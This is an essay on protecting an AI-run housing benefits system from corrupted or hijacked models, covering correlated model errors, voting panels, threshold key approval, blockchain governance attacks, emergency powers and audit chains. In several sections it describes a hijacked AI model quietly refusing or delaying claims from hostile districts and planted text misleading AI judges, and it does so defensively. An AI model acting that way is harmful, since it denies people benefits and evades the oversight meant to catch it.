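Seven well-separated machines can't protect Leila if they all run the same corrupted model. Each would process her file correctly, reach the same wrong answer and confirm the others' result. Running copies of one model protects against someone who seizes a few servers, but not against someone who controls the update channel or the standing instructions, because that person can change the answer on every machine.

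The obvious remedy is to run models from different suppliers. Suppose three models each decide 5% of claims wrongly, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This assumes that whenever two models are wrong, they give the same answer. If the two wrong models awarded Leila different amounts, there would be no majority, and a caseworker could take over.

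However, the three models will share parts such as the register that supplies Leila's income, the program that turns her documents into text, or the software that counts the votes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody controls one of these and can make every decision wrong. The chance of a wrong decision is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.7%, or about 2.7%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the shared part. Adding two more models reduces it only to about 2.1%, while halving the risk in the shared part and keeping three models reduces it to 1.7%. An attacker who controlled the shared part could also make every decision wrong at once, whereas the mistakes behind the 0.7% would be spread over the year.

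### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation, and software engineers tested it long before language models existed. They hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the majority result is used. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. Students at two American universities wrote them from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

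Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test in 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times as often as independent programs would have. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. They made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others, not because they copied each other or had a bad specification.

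The programmers were students and the programs had at most about a thousand lines, which critics could object to. Knight and Leveson point out that their most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. They conclude that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate claims about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

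A ministry can't establish that its models fail independently by testing alone. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. To check whether three models fail together less than once in a million claims, a ministry would need several million test claims with known correct answers.

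### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies, so a government that bought the three best models would get ones more likely to share mistakes when they are wrong.

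Models also seem to make the same mistakes on questions about public administration. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on ten areas of law. The models did worst on administrative and procedural law, with an average of 71% correct in each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The vote included some fairly weak models, and a few questions depended on documents the models hadn't received, so a ministry could probably get more accurate answers.

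In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if its members had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. The test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so a panel should do better on routine benefit claims.

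Adding more models to a vote can't remove a tendency to err that they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate that holds however many models vote. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their underlying tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of models will still be wrong about 1% of the time.

Different models' errors are related, but it is uncertain how strongly, partly because some of the measured agreement comes from bad exam questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 medical questions and found 107 that every model got wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. A newer model used to check the answer key flagged it as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. In a much smaller test of models from six companies,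 *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.43, which fell to 0.21 under different grading.

Choosing models from different suppliers is a poor way to reduce the correlation between them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The difference was much smaller on another set of questions, but a ministry could reasonably try pairing a leading model with an open-weight one.

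Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe a way to choose models with little computation. They compressed the answers of 38 models in pairs, as one would compress files. The combined answers of two models compress well if the models write in similar patterns. The least similar pairs had about half as much above-chance agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou tested models alone, but they argue that a comparison should also cover the instructions, memory and tools around them. Three models supplied under separate contracts may be less different than they seem if they receive the same standing instructions and search results.

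### What one hijacked vote can do

All these measurements concern honest mistakes rather than capture. Two models may both misread a rule because they learned from the same websites, but a loyalty that an engineer secretly trains into one company's model won't normally appear in a competitor's. Voting may therefore protect a country better against a corrupt supplier than against ordinary error. It may also help against planted text, since *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that committees of models have proved effective at making AI judges more resistant to such text. If three models voted, a landlord who hid a sentence in a tenancy agreement would have to mislead two of them.

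If one of three models is hijacked, it decides every claim on which the other two disagree. If the two honest models are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, they disagree on 9.5% of claims. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, they disagree on only 5.7%, which leaves the hijacker fewer claims to decide, but they are both wrong on the same claim much more often (2.15% of the time instead of 0.25%).

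Lamport and his co-authors see little harm in such cases, because a few traitors can change a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither decision could be called bad. This is sensible for a single battle. But if a hijacked model turned every close case in 30 districts into a refusal, the hijacker would be deciding all of those cases, even though each refusal might be defensible on its own.

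The ministry could act automatically only when all three models agree, and send every other case to a person. Airliners and railways already treat disagreement between programs as a warning. On the Airbus A310, a large difference between two programs disconnects the automatic control of the wing flaps, and a Swedish railway system turns the signals red when its programs disagree. A benefits system has no equally safe default, because a family can lose its home if a payment is delayed. Three independent models that each have a 5% error rate would also disagree on about 14% of claims. At the earlier estimate of an hour and a half per claim, reviewing those disagreements would take about 140 caseworkers if the ministry received a million claims a year.

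This rule also makes delays easier for the minister who wants them. He needs to hijack only one model instead of a majority, because that model can object to every claim from hostile districts and send them all to the queue. The ministry should therefore count how often each model objects in each district, since a model that objects to 14% of claims nationally but 90% in one town would be easy to notice.

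Voting among several models gives much less protection if one attacker can control several suppliers. For example, a government could order three companies under its jurisdiction to make the same change. Models could also share faults because one was trained on another's answers. A ministry that fears a foreign government should choose suppliers from different countries, even if their models are slightly worse.

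### When honest machines give different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies that nobody has tampered with may give different reasons for the same decision and sometimes, in a close case, different decisions. A replication system that compared their whole answers would wrongly flag such copies as compromised. Engineers can switch off the random choice, but small rounding differences may remain because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order. It is more practical to compare only the parts that matter, such as the outcome, the amount and a code for the reason.

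A tool meant to make separately written programs comparable can also introduce a shared fault. Rounding differences had made correct programs look faulty in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers approximately. Four of the 27 programs then compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases, partly because the function was only approximate.

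Asking one model the same question many times adds almost nothing to asking it once. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on questions that called for rough numerical estimates. It found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors in repeated answers from the same model, and 0.59 between the errors of different models. By Kohli's formula, thirty answers from one model count as 1.1 independent votes, and thirty from different models count as 1.65.

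Discretion is harder to handle than randomness. Leila's income is a matter of fact, but reasonable people may disagree about whether she is in "genuine hardship". A vote among the models only shows which reading is most common among them, and it could make that reading hard to escape. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but Leila couldn't count on an independent opinion if she appealed to another supplier's model.

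The ministry could have the models vote on facts and arithmetic and leave judgments about hardship to an official. If there are too many cases for that, a tribunal could publish a few hundred example cases with the decisions it considers right, and the ministry could reject any model that departs from them too often. This wouldn't prove that the tribunal's reading of hardship is correct, but to detect capture, the ministry needs to know only whether a model has departed from that authorised reading.

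### The cost, and the case for one strong centre

Writing several versions of a program by hand costs several times as much as writing one, which discouraged most organisations from trying. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method. However, versions written by the same model may share its mistakes.

Running several AI models would cost little for a national benefits system. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, all 12 models together cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model and were no more accurate. The best group of four was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, at 3.1 times the price. But even all 12 together cost only about two cents a question. If a benefit claim cost a hundred times as much, a million claims a year would cost about two million dollars. Nananukul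 and Kejriwal suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. This saves money when checking for ordinary errors but doesn't protect against hijacking, because an attacker can make a hijacked model appear certain.

The larger burdens are staff and time. If parliament raises the savings limit, three suppliers have to change and test their systems, and the models will give conflicting results until the last supplier has finished. If the ministry installs a security update on every machine at once, any fault in it reaches them all, but updating the machines one at a time leaves the last one with the old weakness for longer. The rules for changing the machines, including how many key holders must approve a change, therefore matter as much as the number of machines.

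More machines also mean more places to attack. Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because it has more parts that can fail. For an AI decision system, the effect depends on what the attacker wants. Every site that decides Leila's claim holds her file, so one break-in is enough to read it. To change or stop decisions in a system of four machines that can tolerate one liar, an attacker needs at least two. Suppose that the sites fall independently, each with the yearly probability shown:

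| What the attacker wants | One centre, 1% | Four good sites, 2% each | Four weak sites, 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | 1% | 7.8% | 34% |
| Change or stop decisions | 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Four well-secured sites protect against altered decisions much better than one centre does, even though each site is easier to break into. This advantage disappears once the risk of a break-in reaches about 4.2% per site, and four weak sites are worse than one centre in every respect. Using four sites reduces privacy however secure they are, so a ministry might send the additional machines only the facts they need and leave out Leila's name and medical details.

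This strengthens the case for a single strong centre with a good security team, which can also repair a weakness everywhere within hours. A small country that spread the same staff over four sites might move from the second column of numbers to the third. The case for a single centre is strongest when the threat is outside hackers. It is much weaker when the threat is a fire like the one in Daejeon, or a ruler, who would have to appoint only one obedient director.

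### Estonia's separate registers and its copy abroad

Estonia has combined separate systems with some central defence since 2001. Its agencies keep their own registers and exchange data directly, rather than through a central database, over a network called X-Road. Each agency has a gateway that encrypts and signs its messages and keeps a record of them. A central authority decides who may join, sets the security rules and helps to defend the network.

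This is a federation, which is different from replication. It limits how much one break-in reveals, because someone who broke into the land register would not automatically be able to read tax records. But only the tax office answers questions about Leila's income, with no vote among replicas. If somebody falsified her income there, the signature would only confirm that the figure came from the tax office. For better protection, a ministry could compare the figure with a record from another source, such as her payslip or a bank record.

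Estonia also prepared for losing its machines at home. Cyberattacks had disrupted its government, banks and newspapers in 2007, and in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important registers in a data centre there, with protections similar to those of an embassy. The copies protect well against a fire or an invasion, but much less against a false entry, which the next backup would include.

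In the same year, researchers discovered a weakness that the separately run registers shared. People logged in to services across the government with identity cards, and the software in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian cards generated secret keys so badly that an attacker might be able to calculate them. In November 2017 the government blocked the affected cards until their holders had updated them. People who used Mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a different chip in a phone's SIM card, could still log in.

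## Dividing the authority to change or stop the system

When Estonia's government blocked the faulty identity cards in November 2017, the decision took effect in every agency's system, even though each agency ran its own. Somebody needed that power, because people with forged identities could have got into many of the registers. But the same power could be used to block the cards of journalists or judges, and keeping the registers separate would not protect them.

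One person can control a system even if it runs on many machines. If a thousand servers in a thousand towns all accept any update that one administrator has signed, that administrator controls them all. Having the servers vote on each decision (Byzantine fault tolerance) doesn't prevent this, because the update reaches every server.

### Six signatures out of nine

Under threshold approval, an action takes effect only if at least t of n key holders approve it. For example, the ministry's servers might reject any new program, weights or standing instructions unless at least six of nine key holders have signed them.

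The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) how to divide a key so that a chosen number of people can rebuild it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses the axis. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any number, so one holder can't work out the secret alone.

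If recovering the secret requires six holders, the line becomes a curve, y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵, where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. It takes at least six points to determine this curve. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a share doesn't narrow down the secret. Padlocks could enforce the same rule, but the cabinet would need 126 of them and each of the nine holders would carry 56 keys.

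Secret sharing is better for recovering a lost key than for approving changes. Whoever combines the shares has the whole key from then on, and the rebuilt key doesn't show which six people took part. For approvals, each holder can sign with her own key while the servers count the signatures and record who signed. An administrator must not be able to change the program that counts the signatures, or he could install a version that accepts only one.

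If an action needs signatures from t of n holders, t corrupt holders can force it and n − t + 1 can block it. With nine holders and six signatures needed, six corrupt holders can force a change and four can block one. The chances below are based on each holder having a 10% probability of being corrupt, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Corrupt holders who can force the action | Chance | Corrupt holders who can block it | Chance |
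|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.3% | 7 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.006% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.00001% | 2 | 23% |

It makes sense to require fewer signatures to stop the system than to change it, because a hijacked system does more harm every hour it runs. If any three of the nine holders can stop it, corrupt holders will almost never be able to block a justified stop. But three corrupt holders could halt the country's pensions on the day they are due, and a 5.3% chance that at least three of the nine are corrupt is uncomfortably high.

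### Who appoints the key holders

The 0.006% in the table does not apply if one office appoints all nine holders. If there is a 10% chance that someone who would fill the posts with friends takes control of that office, the chance that the system is hijacked is also about 10%.

Suppose instead that parliament, the courts and the government each appoint three holders, and that a hijacker has a 10% chance of controlling each body and its appointees. He needs at least two of the three bodies to collect six signatures, and the chance of that is 2.8%. If the ministry required seven signatures, he would need all three, and the chance would fall to 0.1%. But then each body could block every change on its own, and there is a 27% chance that he controls at least one. A country that fears a coup might still choose seven, but six would be better for a country that mostly fears paralysis.

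The holders also need protection from a ruler who wants to replace them. If he can dismiss them at will, he can replace six at once. If they have fixed nine-year terms, with one expiring each year, he would have to wait about six years to appoint six holders lawfully. He could still get parliament to change the terms, but that takes a public vote.

### The internet's root key

Threshold control has protected the root key of the internet's domain name system since 2010. When someone opens a ministry's website, their device first uses this system to look up the site's numerical address. Digital signatures protect the answers against forgery, and each level of the system authenticates the one below, with the single root key at the top. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through IANA, its technical arm.

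IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds the root key. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backup, and five of them are needed to recover it. The holders must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the name system. The policy also publishes the PIN for the officers' smart cards, which is 11223344 for every card, so the protection evidently comes from safes and witnesses rather than the PIN.

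The officers meet about four times a year for a ceremony at one of two sites in the United States. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns different people to run the ceremony, control the safes and witness the proceedings. Each officer brings the key to a safe-deposit box that contains her smart card. The group then uses the root key to sign the keys that Verisign needs for the next three months. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, the ceremony usually takes three to four hours, and IANA invites more than three officers in case somebody's flight is late. The scripts, logs and photographs are public, as are the names of the key holders.

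The operator can bypass the quorum, because the smart cards stay in locked boxes in IANA's building and the officers take home only the keys. If the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to drill the boxes open on film, then hold a proper ceremony once enough officers can attend. So the officers can't physically prevent the operator from using the key, but they make it very hard to do so unnoticed. Both sites are also under American jurisdiction, wherever the officers live.

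Replacing the root key takes years. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff generated the current one on 26 April 2024. ICANN published it in January 2025 so that internet providers could add it to the keys their systems trust. It began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026, having warned that systems without it might no longer be able to look up addresses (ICANN, 2026). According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of problems in some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April. It delayed the only earlier change by a year, to 2018, because it had seen signs that many systems weren't ready.

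A ministry could likewise choose key holders from separate employers, keep a public record and allow a long overlap between old and new keys. But its key holders would have a harder job than the crypto officers, who watch a routine procedure and confirm that everyone follows the script. The ministry's holders would have to judge whether one line in a 2,000-line update will delay claims from certain postcodes. If the six holders don't understand what they sign, they are a weak safeguard, so each would need an expert who doesn't work for the supplier.

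### Three takeovers of blockchain votes

Blockchains are useful for studying divided authority because many independent machines keep the same ledger and the votes are mostly public. On most blockchains, influence depends on how many tokens someone holds, and anyone can buy them.

On Steem, the blockchain of the social network Steemit, elected "witnesses" produce the blocks of new entries. *SteemOps* (2021) explains that users' votes are weighted by their tokens and that each user can vote for up to 30 witnesses. Only the top 20 have a permanent place, and because each token can count towards all 20, a group with 51% of the voting tokens can fill every place. If each token counted for only one candidate, a well-organised 49% could win ten.

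In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steemit, along with its reserve of roughly a fifth of all Steem tokens. The company had promised not to vote with this reserve, but the witnesses didn't trust Sun to keep the promise, so they froze the reserve. On 2 March three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, used tokens their customers had deposited to vote for Sun's candidates, who soon held all 20 witness places. Binance's chief executive said he had thought he was approving a routine upgrade, and Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. After a stalemate, many of Sun's opponents left on 20 March for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that omitted the company's reserve, but nobody reversed the takeover of Steem itself.

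Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, lost its funds in April 2022 to an attacker who briefly held a majority of the votes. Under an emergency rule, a proposal could take effect after 24 hours, instead of at the end of the normal voting period, if holders of two-thirds of the votes supported it. The attacker got this majority by borrowing about a billion dollars in a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. The malicious proposal looked like a donation to Ukraine, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023).

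Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, put the damage from the attack on Beanstalk at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* gives a profit of more than $180 million, but the lower figure is more credible because part of the loss was in Beanstalk's own currency, which collapsed. The money was never recovered. Beanstalk then put a group of people with separate keys in charge of changes, as *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports.

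Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In May 2023 its voters approved a proposal that supposedly repeated an earlier, harmless one. The new proposal contained a hidden function that let its author replace the proposal's code after the vote. The attacker used this to create 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, and took some of the project's tokens. The takeover was reversed only because the attacker chose, a few days later, to propose returning control.

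The machines worked correctly in all three cases, and none of the attackers needed to control them. Running Beanstalk's ledger on ten times as many computers would have made no difference. Feichtinger and colleagues studied 28 incidents and found that weaknesses in human and economic arrangements contributed to most of them, while professional auditors looked mainly at the code.

A few voters often hold much of the voting power, even without an attack. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias and colleagues, 2023) measured voting power in two large lending and trading projects. Ten voters held 58% of it in Compound and 45% in Uniswap, and proposals in Compound needed on average fewer than three voters to reach half the votes cast. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 such projects and found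 an exception in Dxdao, where the largest voter has about 5% and nobody can sell their votes. Counting addresses may overstate the number of independent voters, because one person can vote from several, as a large holder known as Humpy apparently did in the Balancer project.

A government's key holders couldn't sell their posts on an exchange, so a takeover like Beanstalk's is unlikely. Steem is a closer comparison, because the exchanges cast other people's votes without their knowledge. If a ministry had nine key holders in nine cities, and they all left their keys with the same IT contractor because the signing software was inconvenient, the contractor would control all nine votes.

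Sun's opponents could also copy the software and the ledger and carry on elsewhere, a remedy that citizens don't have. If Leila copied the housing benefit system, her copy would have no money to pay her benefit.

### What has to survive a stop

The authority to stop a system does little good if officials are afraid to use it. In April 2022, criminals attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, which shut down its tax and customs systems. Customs officers went back to paper, goods piled up at the ports, and the main systems were out of action for about two months. A ministry that expects similar disruption will hesitate to stop its AI decision system on suspicion alone, and a hijacker can rely on that hesitation.

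The ministry therefore needs a manual procedure that its staff have practised. At an hour and a half per claim, processing a million claims a year would take about 1,000 caseworkers, the staff the ministry automated to avoid employing. It could instead keep 100 and repeat last month's payment to existing claimants without a check. The caseworkers would then handle about 8,300 new claims a month, roughly one in ten, starting with families who face eviction. Some people would get money they weren't entitled to, but the ministry could recover most of it later.

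The caseworkers will forget how to process claims by hand unless they do some real ones every week. They also need the forms, the current rules and a list of claimants stored where the system can't reach them. A manual kept only on the ministry's internal website may go offline with everything else.

A clean copy of the records has to be older than the hijacking. If somebody began altering incomes in March and the ministry finds out in September, the latest backup contains the false figures. The copy from February is clean, but it lacks six months of births, deaths and new addresses. The ministry can rebuild the register if it has also kept a separate log of every change since then and the person or program that made it. Staff can then reapply the legitimate changes and leave out the others.

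Courts need to be able to order a reversal, and someone needs to be able to carry it out. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis, a company that runs a blockchain service, to help recover assets stolen from another project, Wormhole. The people who jointly held the keys to Oasis's software used them to recover the assets. The order worked because the court could find the key holders and compel them to act. But anyone who controlled those people might have been able to take other customers' assets the same way.

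Reversing a housing benefit decision can mean correcting other offices' records as well as paying Leila what she is owed. If the system marked her as a suspected fraudster and the tax office copied the mark, correcting the original leaves the copy in place. The system has to record which offices received each decision so that the judge knows whom to order to correct it. If she has lost her flat in the meantime, no order will get it back, which is a good reason to make the system easy to stop.

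### Declaring an emergency and ending it

Beanstalk's emergency rule was meant to let the project respond quickly to danger, but it also let the attacker skip the normal voting period. Emergency powers in a government system could be misused in the same way. If a minister can declare an emergency and then change the standing instructions with his signature alone, the nine key holders protect claimants only as long as he chooses not to declare one.

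Emergency powers are safer if the person who declares the emergency isn't the one who gains them. For example, the head of the cyber security agency might declare an emergency, and the key holders would then get the right to stop the system or restore an old version. The declaration shouldn't make it any easier to introduce new instructions, since responding to an attack rarely requires them.

Someone other than the person who declares an emergency should be able to end it. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, and within about three hours 190 members had voted unanimously to demand it. He complied before morning. The vote nearly didn't happen, because soldiers had entered the building and some members had to climb fences to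 get in. If the members had needed to log in through a platform that the president's office administered, he could have stopped the vote without sending any soldiers.

A declared emergency should also expire automatically. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared during the 1979 Iranian hostage crisis every year for more than four decades. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency there ends within 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs the votes of 60% of parliament's members.

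Key holders could follow a similar rule. Three signatures might stop the system for 72 hours, five for two weeks and seven for longer. The same three people couldn't order a second stop without more support. The three corrupt holders from the table could therefore delay pensions by three days, but they couldn't extort the country by keeping the system stopped for months.

However, ending a stop automatically is dangerous if it switches a hijacked system back on. When the 72-hour stop ends, the system should restart from the last version that nobody disputes. If the holders can't agree on one, payments should continue by hand. This also reduces the incentive to abuse a stop, because the people who ordered it don't choose what runs afterwards.

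### When vetoes protect the wrong thing

The main objection to dividing authority is that it protects whatever is already in place, including errors. Suppose four of nine holders can block a change, and the standing instructions wrongly count lodgers' rent as income. If four holders like the savings, they can keep the error in place, and a rule meant to protect claimants ends up hurting them. Likewise, a hijacker who added a sentence to the instructions before the threshold existed needs the support of only four holders to keep it there.

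Urgent repairs may also have to wait. If each of the nine holders has a 20% chance of being unreachable on a given night, fewer than six will be available on about 8.6% of nights, or one in twelve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access in less than 13 hours. A ministry that had to find six people and explain the problem to each might lose most of that time even when enough holders were available.

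The blockchain projects Lido and Frax have tried to solve this by letting certain trusted people make proposals that take effect unless enough votes go against them, as Pahari and colleagues describe. A ministry could handle routine corrections the same way, with a repair taking effect after 24 hours unless four key holders object. A holder who is asleep or on holiday would then not delay a repair, but she wouldn't stop a bad change either, so the rule should not extend to standing instructions or to the choice of key holders.

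The more important a change is, the longer it can wait after approval, which gives journalists, opposition parties and claimants' lawyers time to read it. Eleven of the 48 projects wait between one and seven days before a vote starts, and eight don't wait at all. A delay helps only if people can see exactly what will take effect. Beanstalk's attacker had to wait 24 hours, but his proposal pointed to a program that he hadn't published yet, so there was nothing to review. At Tornado Cash, the program changed after the vote. The key holders should therefore sign the finished program, so that the servers would reject any later change.

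Approvals can also expire. If every version of the standing instructions lapses after two years unless six holders renew it, nobody can keep an old error by blocking its correction. But four holders could then let a lawful rule lapse, so the ministry would need a fallback, such as the text of the statute and caseworkers who apply it. For most instructions, it is probably better to let a court order the correction and require the holders to sign it. The court should also settle disputes between the holders and an elected parliament, because nine unelected people shouldn't be able to block a benefit reform they dislike.

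Most of the 48 projects also give a trusted authority a veto over results. Pahari and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the projects more secure, but argue that it cripples the promise of decentralised government. That is a fair criticism of projects that promised their members self-government, but it matters less for a state, which already has courts and auditors with legal duties, provided that the veto holder can only block changes. A veto holder who could also introduce changes would have the same power as a single administrator.

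Separate rules for repairs are the most useful answer to the objection, but somebody will try to pass off a change of policy as a repair. The attackers of SolarWinds and xz hid their code in ordinary updates. The servers should classify a change by what it does, not by what its author calls it. A single engineer might be allowed to close a connection, cancel a credential or restore the previous version, unless the holders had withdrawn that version as unsafe. Anything that adds new code or text would need the usual signatures. If payments failed, the programmer on duty could restore last week's version alone, but would need those signatures to add a condition about postcodes.

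## Auditing: proving what runs and checking what it decides

Suppose six of the nine key holders have read a change to the housing benefit software and signed it. They still have to trust that the program was built from the source code they read, that the ministry's servers are running it, and that the answers come from the model the supplier promised. Engineers can check each of these, with varying success. But an approved program can still contain a fault that nobody noticed, so somebody also has to check its decisions.

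### From the source code to Leila's letter

If the ministry publishes its source code and standing instructions, anyone can search them for a condition about postcodes, but they can't tell whether the servers are running what was published.

A reproducible build lets people check that a program was made from a particular source code. Normally, two people who translate the same source code get slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the time of day. Once engineers have removed these differences, a university and an opposition party can each build the benefits program on their own machines, and both should get exactly the file that the key holders signed. They compare the files by computing a fingerprint of each, a short string of characters that changes completely if a single letter of the file changes. If an administrator had added something to the program on the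 build server, the fingerprints would differ. To guard against a compiler like Thompson's, at least one group should build its compiler with independently written tools.

The developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade and can reproduce most of their programs. Model weights are much harder to reproduce, because repeating the training would be hugely expensive and small rounding differences between chips would probably lead to different weights anyway. An outsider can compute the fingerprint of a weights file but can't rebuild the file from the training data.

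An official with the right signatures could still send one region a special version of the program. A public log of releases makes this hard to hide. The log contains the fingerprint of every release, and the servers run only programs that are in it. Each new entry includes a value computed from all the earlier ones, so anyone who saved a later value can tell if the operator changes or removes an old entry.

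Web browsers came to rely on such logs after a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates vouching for the identity of websites. In 2011 intruders issued false certificates in the company's name, and somebody used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. The main browsers now reject any certificate that isn't in a public log. Google can therefore see false certificates that carry its name, though the logs don't prevent people from issuing them. A log of government software would also need people to check it and question unusual entries, such as a version released to only one region.

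In remote attestation, a server's processor fingerprints the programs it loads at startup and signs the fingerprints with a key that the manufacturer built in. The processor also signs a new random number from the auditor, so an administrator can't pass off an old statement as current. Since 2024, Apple has combined attestation with a public log of software, and iPhones send certain AI requests only to Apple servers that can attest that they are running software in the log.

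However, people with physical possession of a server have undermined attestation, so it protects a ministry better against a careless supplier than against a ruler who owns the data centre. Attestation also covers only what the processor measures. If the program fetches its standing instructions from a settings page after it has started, an administrator can change them without affecting the attestation statement, unless the engineers have included a fingerprint of those instructions in it.

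If the ministry runs the model itself, attestation can include the fingerprint of the weights. A supplier that provides the model over the internet may not offer this, in which case the ministry sees only the model's text output. One remedy is to deposit a copy of the weights with an independent body, such as the national audit office, and to store the exact input behind every decision. The audit office can then rerun cases and compare the outcomes. If unaltered copies disagree on 0.5% of cases because of rounding, the office should expect about 50 disagreements in 10,000 reruns. If somebody has made the running system refuse one additional claim in 200, the office will find about 100, far more than chance would explain.

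Researchers have also developed ways to prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. For large models, producing such a proof has taken many times as much computing as producing the answer.

| Link | What it proves | Whom one still has to trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published source | What the text contains | Whoever turns it into a program | Routine for free software, much rarer for government systems |
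| Reproducible build | The program comes from that text | The makers of the build tools | Established for much free software, impractical for trained weights |
| Release log | Everyone can see the same list of versions | Outsiders who read and compare the list | Routine for web certificates, less common for software |
| Remote attestation | The machine loaded a listed version | The chip maker and anyone who can touch the machine | On sale from large cloud companies |
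| Check of the model | Answers match the declared weights | Whoever keeps the reference copy | Reruns are practical, mathematical proofs still experimental |

Even with all five links in place, the ministry would know only that the approved program had made the decision. The program could still contain a fault that the reviewers had missed.

### What outsiders found in Swiss Post's code

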